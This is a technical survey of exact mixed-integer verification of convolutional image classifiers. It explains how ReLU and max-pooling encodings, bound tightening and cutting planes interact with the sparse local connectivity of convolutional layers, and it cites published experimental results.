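# Local Connectivity in the Exact Verification of Convolutional Networks

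## What an exact verification problem contains, and what convolution changes

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, because a change to a picture too small for a person to notice can flip the network's answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A verifier takes a network, a picture and a limit on the size of the change, and tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the limit. Given enough time, an exact verifier always produces either that proof or a genuine adversarial example.

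Image networks are usually convolutional. A neuron in a convolutional layer reads only a small window of the previous layer, whereas a neuron in a fully connected layer reads all of it. Exact verifiers encode the network as variables and constraints for a solver. Small windows make some parts of this encoding much smaller but leave others unchanged, including the part that usually determines how long the solver takes.

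### The robustness question

The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) states the property as an implication. Suppose the network gives picture x the label c. The network is robust at x within a limit Δ if every picture x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ Δ also gets the label c. The bars stand for a distance, most commonly the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1 independently of the others.

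Checking every possible image one at a time is infeasible. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one step out of 255, there are already 3^3072 images to check.

Exact verifiers therefore search for a counterexample. MIPVerify, the verifier from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), recurs throughout this literature. It uses a solver to search for a picture x′ within the limit on which some wrong label scores higher than the right one. If no such x′ exists, the network is robust at x. If the solver finds one, it is an adversarial example, and anyone can check it by running the network.

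Meng and colleagues call a verifier sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. Exact verifiers are both. Incomplete verifiers reason about a set of outputs larger than the network can produce. Their proofs are valid, but a property they fail to prove may still hold, because the output that violates it may be one the network can't produce. Their bounds can therefore be loose. For one digit classifier and a pixel limit of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues determined that exactly 4.38% of the test images were already misclassified or had an adversarial example. A strong attack had found 4.11%, and the best earlier incomplete method could only guarantee that the figure was at most 5.82%. With a time limit (Tjeng and colleagues allowed 1,200 seconds of solving per image), an exact verifier also leaves some cases undecided.

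### One binary variable for each unstable ReLU

A neuron in these networks first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, x = w·z + b, where z holds the inputs, w the weights and b a constant. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, y = max(x, 0). Solvers handle the weighted sum easily because it is a linear equation. The difficulty comes from the ReLU's kink at zero.

Before building the encoding, the verifier computes bounds l ≤ x ≤ u that hold for every allowed picture. If u ≤ 0 the ReLU always outputs zero, and if l ≥ 0 it always passes x through unchanged. Either way the ReLU is stable and a linear equation replaces it. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is unstable. Tjeng and colleagues then introduce a binary variable a, which may only be 0 or 1, and write four inequalities:

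- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the third inequality gives y ≤ 0, which together with the first forces y = 0. The second then requires x ≤ 0, and the fourth restates the bound x ≥ l. When a = 1, the fourth gives y ≤ x, which together with the second forces y = x. The first then requires x ≥ 0, and the third restates the bound x ≤ u. So the inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly, and a indicates which side of the kink the neuron is on. A problem with linear constraints over both real and integer variables is called a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP.

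Solvers first relax such a program by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The permitted pairs (x, y) then fill a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). With l = −2 and u = 3, for example, the relaxation allows y to be anything from 0 to 1.2 when x = 0, although the true value is 0. If the relaxed problem contains no adversarial example, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver may have to use branch and bound, which picks a binary variable, treats a = 0 and a = 1 as separate cases, relaxes the problem again within each, and discards any case that the bounds already settle.

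With n unstable ReLUs there can be 2^n cases, so *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the complexity of MIPVerify as exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs. This is a worst case, and on the digit classifier above, Tjeng and colleagues' solver settled more than 95% of the images without splitting on any binary variable.

The bounds l and u determine which ReLUs need a binary variable and how large the triangle is for those that do. Some earlier encodings replaced both bounds with a single constant, M = max(−l, u), using −M as the lower bound and M as the upper. When Tjeng and colleagues made that change in their own verifier, the mean time per image on the same classifier rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds, most of it spent computing bounds.

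Interval arithmetic is the method of getting bounds that takes the least computation. It sets each input of a neuron to whichever end of its range makes the sum largest or smallest. If every pixel may move by ε in both directions, the range of x for a first-layer neuron has width 2ε times the sum of the absolute weights. These first-layer bounds are exact because the pixels vary independently. In deeper layers, a neuron's inputs depend on each other, and interval arithmetic ignores this dependence, so its bounds become too wide.

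### A convolution is a matrix with mostly zeros

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the convolutional layer by restricting a fully connected one. It starts with a layer that maps an image of 1,000×1,000 pixels to a grid of the same size, with a separate weight for every pair of pixel and grid position, 10^12 in all. The first restriction is that a weight may depend only on the offset between pixel and grid position, so that a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. This leaves about 4 million different weights. The second restriction, locality, sets the weights to zero beyond some distance Δ, usually below 10, which leaves about 4Δ² weights.

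The textbook counts the weights that training has to learn. For verification, the number of nonzero coefficients in the constraints matters more. Under the first restriction alone, each neuron still depends on the whole picture, so the matrix keeps its 10^12 entries, though many of them are equal. Locality sets most of those entries to zero. With Δ = 1, a 3×3 window, about 9 million nonzero entries remain.

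The survey *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes locally connected layers, which keep the windows of a convolution but give every position its own weights. Such a layer needs many more learned weights than a convolution but has exactly as many nonzeros. Repeated weights are still convenient for storing the original layer, but the repetition no longer holds once a verifier computes bounds through several layers.

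Dumoulin and Visin (2016) give a small example in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. A 3×3 kernel (the block of weights, also called a filter) slides over a 4×4 image and stops at four positions. If the image is unrolled into a list of 16 numbers and the output into a list of four, the convolution becomes a 4×16 matrix. Each row holds the same nine weights, placed at the columns of the pixels under the kernel, with zeros elsewhere. This matrix is hardly sparse, with 36 nonzeros among 64 entries. The proportion of nonzeros falls quickly as images grow, because the kernel stays the same size. On a 28×28 image, each row would have nine nonzeros among 784 entries.

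Real layers add a few details that don't change this description. The kernel may move more than one pixel at a time, a distance called the stride, which gives the matrix fewer rows. Software often surrounds the picture with a border of zeros, called padding. Padding is also a linear map, and *A Simple Sparse Matrix Vector Multiplication Approach to Padded Convolution* (2024) writes it as a separate sparse matrix that multiplies the picture before the convolution is applied. A layer usually applies many filters, and each produces its own grid, or channel. A filter in the next layer reads its window in all of those channels.

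A neuron's fan-in is the number of earlier values it takes directly as input. For a k×k kernel over C channels, the fan-in is k²C, or somewhat less at the edges, where part of the window lies on padding.

### A network to count with

The digit classifier in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments takes a 28×28 greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its first layer applies 16 filters of 4×4 with stride 2 and a one-pixel border of padding. Dumoulin and Visin give the output size along one side as ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, for input size i, padding p, kernel size k and stride s, where the brackets mean rounding down. Each side of the first layer's output is therefore (28 + 2 − 4)/2 + 1 = 14, and the layer has 14 × 14 × 16 = 3,136 neurons. The second layer applies 32 filters of 4×4 with the same stride and padding, which gives a 7×7 grid and 1,568 neurons. A fully connected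 layer of 100 neurons follows, and then ten scores, one for each digit. Every neuron except the ten scores has a ReLU, for a total of 4,804.

The nonzero counts exclude window positions that fall on the padding. Along one side of the image, 14 windows of four pixels have 56 positions in total, but the first and last windows each have one on the padding, which leaves 54. The first layer therefore has 54 × 54 × 16 = 46,656 nonzeros. In the second layer, the seven windows have 26 positions off the padding along each side, which gives 26 × 26 × 16 × 32 = 346,112 nonzeros.

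| Layer | Neurons | Fan-in away from the edges | Nonzeros | Nonzeros if fully connected | Different weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3,136 | 16 | 46,656 | 2,458,624 | 256 |
| Second convolution | 1,568 | 256 | 346,112 | 4,917,248 | 8,192 |
| Dense layer | 100 | 1,568 | 156,800 | 156,800 | 156,800 |
| Scores | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Whole network | 4,814 | | 550,568 | 7,533,672 | 166,248 |

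Convolution cuts the number of nonzeros in the first layer by a factor of 53 and in the second by a factor of 14. The second factor is smaller because the window stays 4×4 while the grid shrinks from 28×28 to 14×14, so each window covers a larger share of the grid. The 16 channels multiply the counts with and without convolution equally, so they don't change the factor.

Fan-in counts only a neuron's direct inputs. Its receptive field is the whole region of the input image on which it depends. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a recurrence for the field's width. With kernel width k and stride s, r neighbouring positions in one layer depend on s·r + (k − s) positions in the layer before. In the example, one position in the second layer depends on four in the first, and those four depend on 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 in the input. A second-layer neuron therefore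 depends on 10×10 of the 28×28 pixels, and the field widens with every further layer. At the corner of the grid, much of the nominal field lies on padding, which leaves only 7×7 real pixels.

A verifier often needs the same information for an intermediate layer, and Müller and colleagues define dependence sets for this. A neuron's first dependence set contains the neurons that feed directly into it, its second contains everything that feeds directly into those neurons, and so on backwards. If we leave out the ReLU steps, which connect each neuron only to itself, the first dependence set of a second-layer neuron in the example contains 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 of the 3,136 first-layer neurons. Its second dependence set is the block of 100 pixels. The 32 neurons at the same grid position, one for each filter, share both sets.

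The affected region of a set of pixels, found by following the connections forwards, consists of all neurons whose values can change when those pixels change. In the example, two windows along each side cover any one pixel away from the border, so the pixel can affect 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 neurons in the first layer. In the second layer, it can affect two or three grid positions along each side, or at most 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 of the 1,568 neurons. It can affect all 100 neurons in the dense layer that follows.

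### Four measures of size

"The size of the problem" can mean the number of real variables, constraints, nonzeros or binary variables, and convolution affects these differently.

A direct encoding of the example has one real variable for each pixel, two for each ReLU (its input x and its output y) and one for each score, for a total of 784 + 9,608 + 10 = 10,402. Each weighted sum adds one equation regardless of its fan-in, which gives 4,814 equations. Each unstable ReLU adds four inequalities and one binary variable, and each stable ReLU adds one equation. Replacing both convolutions with fully connected layers that have as many neurons does not change the number of real variables, the number of weighted-sum equations or the maximum of 4,804 binary variables. Only the length of the equations changes. The sum for a second-layer neuron grows from 256 terms to 3,136, while the four inequalities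 for an unstable ReLU still have eight coefficients in total.

The number of binaries needed depends on the weights and the allowed change. A small fan-in does not guarantee fewer binaries, because the width of a sum's range depends on the total of its absolute weights, and in a trained network a sum with few weights can still have large ones.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this matters by verifying the example architecture after two kinds of training, both with a pixel limit of 0.1. The first network, trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case error, had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs out of 4,804, and verification took a mean of 3.5 seconds per image. The second, trained on adversarial examples, had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds. Both networks had the same layers, and so the same number of weighted sums and possible connections. Binaries probably don't explain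 the whole difference in time, because the verifier could also rule out more wrong labels in advance for the first network (6.6 out of nine, against 3.1).

The total number of neurons is a poor guide to verification time in their other networks. A larger convolutional network with 48,064 ReLUs had 312 unstable ones and took 46 seconds per image, while a fully connected network with only 500 ReLUs had 298 unstable ones and took 312 seconds. This difference can't be attributed to convolution, because the two networks were trained differently and the verifier could not rule out any wrong labels beforehand for the fully connected one.

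The number of nonzero coefficients also matters, however. Branch and bound solves a linear program for every case it examines, and a program with fewer coefficients is generally quicker to solve. Tjeng and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, in an experiment on the 500-ReLU network. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in its hidden layer and the smallest 25% in its output layer to zero, and rescaled the rest. Mean time fell from 312 seconds to 70, and the share of images on which the solver ran out of time fell from 16% to 3%, while the error rate on ordinary test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. They had expected a benefit from the smaller program and from removing tiny coefficients that cause numerical problems. But changing the weights also changes the bounds, and possibly reduces the number of unstable ReLUs, so the whole speed-up cannot be attributed to the missing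 coefficients.

### Two meanings of "fully connected"

Claims about what locality saves need a baseline, and the phrase "fully connected encoding" covers two different ones.

The first is a fully connected network with the same number of neurons in each layer as the convolutional network. In the example, its layers have 3,136, 1,568 and 100 neurons, and nearly every weight is nonzero, for a total of 7.5 million nonzero weights against 0.55 million in the convolutional network. This comparison is about architecture, but the two networks also compute different functions and come from separate training runs, so their bounds and unstable ReLUs differ too. A difference in solving time therefore combines the effect of shorter equations with the effects of training.

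The second baseline is the same convolutional network with each layer written as a full matrix, zeros included. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, prove that any convolutional layer equals a layer of the form y = ReLU(Wx + b) with the image unrolled into a list, and they call the result a fully connected layer. Most entries of W are zero, and they point out that software can store it in a sparse format. The network's behaviour and the answer to the verification problem stay the same, and so do the unstable ReLUs if the verifier computes the bounds in the same way. A sparse format saves memory and the time to build and multiply matrices.

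That saving hardly matters for the example network, because its two convolutions written out densely have about 7.4 million entries, or 59 megabytes at eight bytes each, which any laptop can hold. But Müller and colleagues report that standard dense matrix routines for computing bounds on a graphics processor ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons. Their own verifier, which is incomplete, uses only the entries inside each dependence set and handles networks of about a million neurons.

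## One mixed-integer program for the whole network

MIPVerify writes the set of allowed pictures, every layer of the network and the condition that a wrong label scores highest as one MILP, which it passes to the commercial solver Gurobi. Small windows shorten the equations in this program and reduce the work of computing the bounds l and u before the search begins. They also keep down the number of extra inequalities a verifier can use to tighten the relaxation of each ReLU, since that number doubles with every additional input.

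### Tightening the bounds in stages

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds beyond the first layer, so Tjeng and colleagues combine it with a slower method. They take the part of the program that leads up to the neuron, let every binary variable in it take fractional values, and solve for the largest and smallest possible x. These bounds account for much of the dependence between inputs that interval arithmetic misses, but they require solving up to two linear programs per neuron.

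Often the extra precision would be useless. Once the verifier has shown that u ≤ 0, for example, a sharper value of u would not change the encoding. MIPVerify therefore works through four steps for each neuron and stops as soon as one of them settles the sign of x:

1. Compute u by interval arithmetic. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is stable.
2. Compute l by interval arithmetic. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is stable.
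3. Compute u again by linear programming and repeat the first test.
4. Compute l again by linear programming and repeat the second test.

Only a neuron that still has l < 0 < u after the fourth step gets a binary variable. Suppose interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.4 to 2.1 and linear programming narrows it to 0.1 to 1.6. The ReLU is then stable and needs no binary variable. First-layer neurons don't need the linear programs, because their interval bounds are already exact.

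Tjeng and colleagues measured the value of this procedure on the example network by switching off parts of it. When they used linear programming from the start, the mean time spent on bounds rose from 3.44 to 7.66 seconds per image, while the mean number of cases examined in the search stayed at 1.91. The staging therefore saved time without adding cases to the search. Computing the bounds for the particular image made a much larger difference. When they used a single set of bounds valid for every possible image and applied the pixel limit only afterwards, the mean search time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds and the mean number of cases from 1.91 to 650.

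Convolution makes bounds easier to compute because only the neurons in a neuron's dependence sets can affect its value. For a second-layer neuron in the example, the linear program needs 100 pixels and 256 first-layer neurons, instead of 784 pixels and 3,136 neurons. Later verifiers build their whole method on small programs of this kind. The linear program for a neuron in the dense layer gets no such reduction. On the example network, Tjeng and colleagues spent 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds for an average image on computing bounds, so small windows help with the step that took nearly all the time. How much time this saved is unknown, since nobody ran the same linear programs with the irrelevant neurons left in.

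### Convolutional and fully connected networks side by side

Tjeng and colleagues verified networks of several shapes on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last column below gives the share of test images for which the verifier reached an answer within the time limit. It is calculated from the gap between the lower and upper bounds they proved on the error rate.

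| Layers | Images and pixel limit | ReLUs | Unstable | Mean time | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutions, dense layer of 100 (the example), trained on a provable bound | MNIST, 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 100% |
| Same layers, trained on adversarial examples | MNIST, 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 97.0% |
| Four convolutions, two dense layers of 512 | MNIST, 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 99.99% |
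| Same layers, trained for the larger limit | MNIST, 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 99 s | 99.93% |
| Two dense layers of 200 | MNIST, 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 100% |
| One dense layer of 500 | MNIST, 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 83.6% |
| Two convolutions, dense layer of 100 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 22 s | 99.6% |
| Nine convolutions with shortcut connections, two dense layers | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 99.7% |

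The table is weak evidence that convolution is the reason the convolutional networks do well. The fully connected network with 400 ReLUs took about as long as the example network, and the verifier settled every image for both. Only the 500-ReLU network was hard to verify, and it was trained with a method none of the others used.

The network with shortcut connections had by far the most unstable ReLUs, yet one of the shorter times. It misclassified 72.9% of the unaltered test images, and each of those is already a counterexample, so much of the test set probably needed no search. On average, the bounds alone also ruled out 6.9 of the nine wrong labels.

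The median image needed no branching on any network in the table except the one with 500 ReLUs. A few hard images account for much of the average. On the example architecture trained on adversarial examples, one image in ten needed more than 200 cases and one in a hundred needed more than 20,000.

Tjeng and colleagues repeated their pruning experiment on the 500-ReLU network with 50% and 90% of the hidden layer's weights set to zero instead of 80%. At 50%, 80% and 90% pruning, the number of nonzero weights fell by factors of 2.0, 4.8 and 9.2, and mean time fell by factors of 1.6, 4.5 and 14. At 90%, the solver ran out of time on only 0.8% of the images.

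The two sets of factors are similar enough to suggest that shorter equations helped reduce the solve times, although those times include runs cut off by the time limit and also reflect the changed bounds. Pruning at the 90% level raised the error on ordinary images to 4.93%, and Tjeng and colleagues think it probably made the network less robust as well. Pruning can also remove connections to pixels anywhere in the picture. With 80% of its weights gone, a neuron still takes input from about 157 pixels on average, and there is no reason for them to lie close together. It therefore lacks the compact dependence set of a convolutional neuron.

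These were very large networks for an exact verifier at the time. Reluplex, the leading exact method until then, was about 100 to 1,000 times slower at finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Some of the speed came from the Gurobi solver. The mean time on the example network was 3.5 seconds with Gurobi, compared with 19 seconds with Cbc and 36 seconds with GLPK, which are both open-source.

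By the mid-2020s, leading exact verifiers such as α,β-CROWN ran their own branch and bound and computed bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor, instead of giving the entire network to a general solver. The times in the table are therefore a poor guide to what verifiers can do in 2026. The comparisons between encodings remain more useful, because they concern the same network and the same solver. A single MILP is still practical for small networks, and work from 2025 still uses MIPVerify as a point of reference.

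### Max-pooling with fewer binary variables

Many convolutional networks follow a convolution with max-pooling, which replaces each small block of a channel by its largest value. Like the ReLU, the maximum is piecewise linear, so an exact encoding needs binary variables. Tjeng and colleagues assign a binary variable to each input of the block and require exactly one of these variables to equal 1, which marks the input that attains the maximum. They first drop any input whose upper bound lies below another input's lower bound, since it can never be the largest.

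Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, number the inputs of the block and write the number of the largest one in binary. A p×q block then needs ⌈log₂(pq)⌉ binary variables instead of pq, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 2×2 block with inputs x₁ to x₄ and output y, two variables a₁ and a₂ are enough:

- y ≥ x₁, y ≥ x₂, y ≥ x₃ and y ≥ x₄
- y ≤ x₁ + M(a₁ + a₂)
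- y ≤ x₂ + M(1 − a₁ + a₂)
- y ≤ x₃ + M(a₁ + 1 − a₂)
- y ≤ x₄ + M(1 − a₁ + 1 − a₂)

Here M is a constant at least as large as any possible difference between two inputs. If a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, the bracket in the inequality for x₂ is zero, which leaves y ≤ x₂. Since y ≥ x₂ also holds, y = x₂, and the other lower bounds then force x₂ to be the largest of the four inputs. The other upper bounds each add at least M, so they have no effect. Each of the other three settings of a₁ and a₂ selects a different input in the same way.

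When pq is not a power of two, some binary numbers correspond to no input, and each is excluded by its own constraint. A 3×3 block, for example, needs four binary variables instead of nine. Four variables have 16 settings, but the block has only nine inputs, so seven constraints exclude the unused settings.

Fewer binary variables don't guarantee a faster search, because the relaxation can be weaker. For example, when four inputs can each lie between 0 and 1 and all equal 0 in a relaxed solution, their true maximum is 0. With M = 1 and both binary variables at one half, the binary-number encoding allows y to be as large as 1, a limit already known from the input ranges. The encoding with one variable per input allows at most 0.75. It also benefits more from good bounds. If the bounds prove that one input is always the largest, Tjeng and colleagues can drop the other three and need no binary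 variable.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested their encoding on an MNIST classifier with one convolutional layer of three 15 × 15 filters, 2 × 2 pooling and ten output scores. Each filter is applied at 14 × 14 positions, so the layer has 588 ReLUs and 147 pooling blocks. The blocks need 294 binary variables instead of 588.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked an unusual set of properties, namely whether the label stays the same when the picture is shifted, enlarged or shrunk, or when its brightness and contrast change. For brightness and contrast, the verifier settled between 97 and 100 of 100 images within 200 seconds each, with mean times of 1 to 10 seconds. It settled only five images for shifts of at most one pixel, but 90 for shifts of up to nine pixels. Kouvaros and Lomuscio suspect that this difference comes from optimisations inside Gurobi that apply only in some cases. A wider range of shifts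 also contains more counterexamples, which may matter as much.

At most seven of the 100 images were robust in any of Kouvaros and Lomuscio's experiments, so the times mostly measure how long the solver takes to find a counterexample, which is usually easier than completing a proof. They did not run the encoding with one variable per input for comparison, so it is unclear how much time the smaller number of binary variables saved.

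### What the basic ReLU encoding leaves out

The triangle that relaxes a ReLU is the smallest convex region containing all the true pairs (x, y). No tighter convex relaxation is possible if the verifier uses only the sum x = w·z + b. But the verifier also has a range for each input in z, and the triangle does not depend on these ranges once l and u are fixed.

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the loss with a neuron that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes the sum x = z₁ + z₂ − 1.5. At z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, the sum is −0.5, so the true output is 0, but the basic encoding allows y = 0.25 when the binary variable a is 0.5. The sum ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the two upper limits on y are 0.5a and z₁ + z₂ − 1.5a, which both equal 0.25 at this point.

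Their remedy is a family of inequalities, one for each subset I of the inputs with nonzero weight. Let Lᵢ be the end of input i's range that makes wᵢzᵢ smallest, and Uᵢ the end that makes it largest. The inequality for I is

y ≤ Σ_{i in I} wᵢ(zᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) + (b + Σ_{i not in I} wᵢUᵢ)·a

When a = 1, the right-hand side uses the actual values of the inputs in I and the values of the other inputs that maximise the sum, so it is at least the true sum. When a = 0, it is the total amount by which the inputs in I exceed their minimum contributions, which is never negative, so the true output y = 0 is allowed. The inequality therefore removes no real behaviour of the neuron. If l and u come from interval arithmetic, the inequality becomes y ≤ u·a when I is empty and y ≤ x − l(1 − a) when I contains every input. These are the two upper limits in the basic encoding, and every other subset gives a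 new inequality.

For the neuron with two inputs, the new inequalities are y ≤ z₁ − 0.5a and y ≤ z₂ − 0.5a. When z₂ = 0, the second inequality forces both a and y to be 0, which rules out the false value of 0.25.

Anderson and colleagues prove that the whole family, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ w·z + b and the ranges of the inputs, describes the neuron as tightly as any linear relaxation can. At every corner of the relaxed region, a is either 0 or 1. They also prove that no inequality in the family is redundant if the ReLU is unstable.

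The result holds for one neuron whose inputs vary independently over a box. First-layer neurons satisfy this condition under an L∞ limit. For deeper neurons, the box contains combinations of inputs that the network can't produce. Even combining perfect descriptions of every neuron does not give a perfect description of the network.

### The number of inequalities

The number of subsets doubles with each additional input, so the family grows exponentially in the fan-in:

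| Neuron | Inputs | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer of the example | 16 | 2^16 = 65,536 |
| Second convolutional layer of the example | 256 | 2^256, about 10^77 |
| First layer of a fully connected network on the same image | 784 | 2^784, about 10^236 |

Only the first of these families is small enough to write down, and even that would be excessive. If all 121 unstable ReLUs of the example network were in the first layer, they would need 7.9 million inequalities.

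The solver doesn't need the full list. It can begin with the basic encoding, solve the relaxation, and look for an inequality that the solution violates. Every inequality in the family has y on the left, so the most violated one has the smallest right-hand side. Each input contributes wᵢ(zᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) to the right-hand side if it belongs to I, and wᵢUᵢa if it doesn't. The solver takes the smaller of the two for each input, and these choices determine I. If the solution satisfies the resulting inequality, it satisfies all the others too. If not, the solver adds the inequality to the program and solves again.

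At the false solution above, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and a = 0.5, the first input contributes 1 if it is in I and 0.5 if it isn't. The second contributes 0 if it is in I and 0.5 if it isn't. Choosing the smaller contribution for each input puts only the second in I. The inequality then gives y ≤ −0.25, which y = 0.25 violates.

Optimisers call an inequality of this kind a cut, because it cuts away part of the relaxed region without removing any true solution. Finding the best cut takes one comparison per input, which is 16 for a first-layer neuron in the example, 256 for a second-layer neuron and 784 for the dense neuron. Comparing the family sizes, 2^16 and 2^784, therefore exaggerates how much small windows reduce the work. The search takes 49 times fewer comparisons for a first-layer neuron than for the dense neuron, and the cut itself is shorter because it can only include inputs inside the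 window. The size of the family doesn't determine how many cuts the solver needs before they stop helping.

Small fan-in doesn't make the basic encoding tighter relative to the range of a neuron's input sum. Anderson and colleagues construct a neuron with an even number η of inputs, each with weight 1 and a range from −γ to γ. If half the inputs are at γ and half at −γ, the true output is 0, but the basic encoding allows any output up to γη/2. This error grows in proportion to η, as does the range of the sum, which has width 2γη, so the error is a quarter of the range whether the neuron has two inputs or 784.

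The verifier can also get the same tightness without an exponential family of constraints. It splits each input of an unstable neuron into two parts, one for a = 0 and one for a = 1, and limits each part to the input's range in that case. One part follows from the other, so the split adds only one variable per input, which acts as a copy of that input. Inputs with zero weight need no copy, so the number of copies equals the number of nonzero weights into unstable neurons. If every ReLU in the example network were unstable, it would need about 550,000 copies, compared with 7.5 million for a fully connected network with as many neurons.

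### How much the tighter relaxation helped

Anderson and colleagues tested the cuts on a network with the same filters and 100-unit dense layer as the example, but no padding. They did not train it for robustness. With a pixel limit of 10/256, they asked how far the score of a chosen wrong label could exceed that of the right one. A proof of robustness needs an upper bound below zero on that difference.

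Without branching or cuts, the basic encoding gave a mean bound of 302 in 3 seconds. Adding the paper's own cuts lowered it to 255 in 8 seconds. Gurobi with its general-purpose cuts reached 247 but took 613 seconds. When stopped after 15 seconds, it had reached only 290. The formulation with copied inputs did not finish its first linear program within 30 minutes on any of the 100 test cases.

These results show that the cuts are efficient, but a bound of 255 is still very far from a proof. The version with copied inputs failed, but it might have done better if it had exploited the small windows. Anderson and colleagues count one copy for every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, or about 4.4 million for this network. Leaving out the zero weights would reduce that to about 330,000.

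They solved a smaller network completely. Its first layer is convolutional, with four 4×4 filters and 676 ReLUs, followed by a convolution without ReLUs and a dense layer of 16 ReLUs. So 98% of its ReLUs read only 16 pixels each. The full-length version of *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* adds a second network with the same layers, trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss. Each pixel could change by at most 0.1, and the solver had a time limit of 1,800 seconds. The times are geometric means over 100 cases, adjusted so that very short runs count for less.

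| Method | Standard training | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Basic encoding, no cuts | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Basic encoding, Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Basic encoding, cuts from the subset family | 174 s | 9 s |
| Copied inputs | 890 s | 1,120 s |

Within a column, the network and its zeros stay the same, so the differences come from the formulation. Solving with the new cuts was 7 times faster than with Gurobi's own on the first network and 47 times faster on the second. On the first network, the basic encoding with Gurobi's cuts did not finish 79 of the 100 cases, and the formulation with copied inputs did not finish 19.

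The weights differ between the two columns, and most of the improvement probably comes from narrower neuron ranges, with very little from the additional zero weights. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the first network largely to its almost completely dense weights, but the L1 penalty raised the share of zero weights only from 0.3% to 4%. The share of ReLUs that the bounds proved stable rose from 27.8% to 73.1%, which leaves about 186 of the 692 ReLUs unstable instead of about 500. One would expect this from the penalty, since the width of a first-layer neuron's range is proportional to the sum of its absolute weights.

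The experiments also don't measure how much the convolution itself contributed, because both networks use it. A fair test would apply the same cuts to a fully connected network of similar difficulty.

### Grouping the inputs

Looking for cuts during the search takes time, and general solvers offer limited control over when it happens. Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, report that earlier researchers added cuts at fewer than 0.025% of the nodes in the search tree, or only before the first branching. They propose choosing a useful subset of the family of cuts before the search starts.

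Tsay and colleagues divide the inputs of each neuron into N groups and treat the weighted sum of each group as a single input. The resulting relaxation is equivalent to keeping only the 2^N inequalities in which every group is either entirely inside I or entirely outside it. One group gives the basic encoding, and one group per input gives the full family. In practice, they split each group's sum into two parts, as in the formulation with copied inputs, instead of writing out the 2^N inequalities. This adds N variables per neuron instead of one per input.

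The number of added variables is therefore the same for a convolutional neuron and a dense one, but the convolutional neuron's constraints are shorter. In Tsay and colleagues' formulation, each weight appears three times, so a second-layer neuron in the example has 768 input coefficients, compared with 9,408 if the layer were fully connected. Small fan-in also makes each group smaller. Four groups in the first layer hold four pixels each, whereas four groups over a whole 28×28 image hold 196 each.

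The choice of which inputs to group together matters. Suppose four inputs between 0 and 1 have weights 1, 1, 100 and 100. If a group contains one small and one large weight, its weighted sum ranges from 0 to 101, and a limit on that sum hardly restricts the input with the small weight. If the weights in a group are similar, the limit restricts its inputs more evenly. Tsay and colleagues therefore sort the weights and divide the sorted list into equal parts. In their tests on a fully connected network, random groups performed worse than sorted ones, and worse still as the number of groups grew.

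Convolution reduces the computation for this step as well, because all neurons of one filter have the same weights and can use the same grouping. In the example network, 48 sorted lists would be enough for all 4,704 convolutional neurons except those at the edges.

Tsay and colleagues verified two convolutional architectures, CNN1 and CNN2, on each set of images. They used linear programs to tighten the bounds for all three formulations. The table shows how many of 100 problems each formulation solved within an hour and, in brackets, its mean time in seconds on the problems that all three solved.

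| Network | Pixel limit | Basic encoding | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN1 | 0.050 | 82 (199) | 92 (27) | 90 (52) |
| MNIST, CNN1 | 0.075 | 30 (633) | 52 (140) | 42 (282) |
| MNIST, CNN2 | 0.075 | 21 (667) | 36 (161) | 31 (306) |
| MNIST, CNN2 | 0.100 | 1 (505) | 5 (135) | 5 (246) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN1 | 0.007 | 99 (101) | 100 (26) | 99 (45) |
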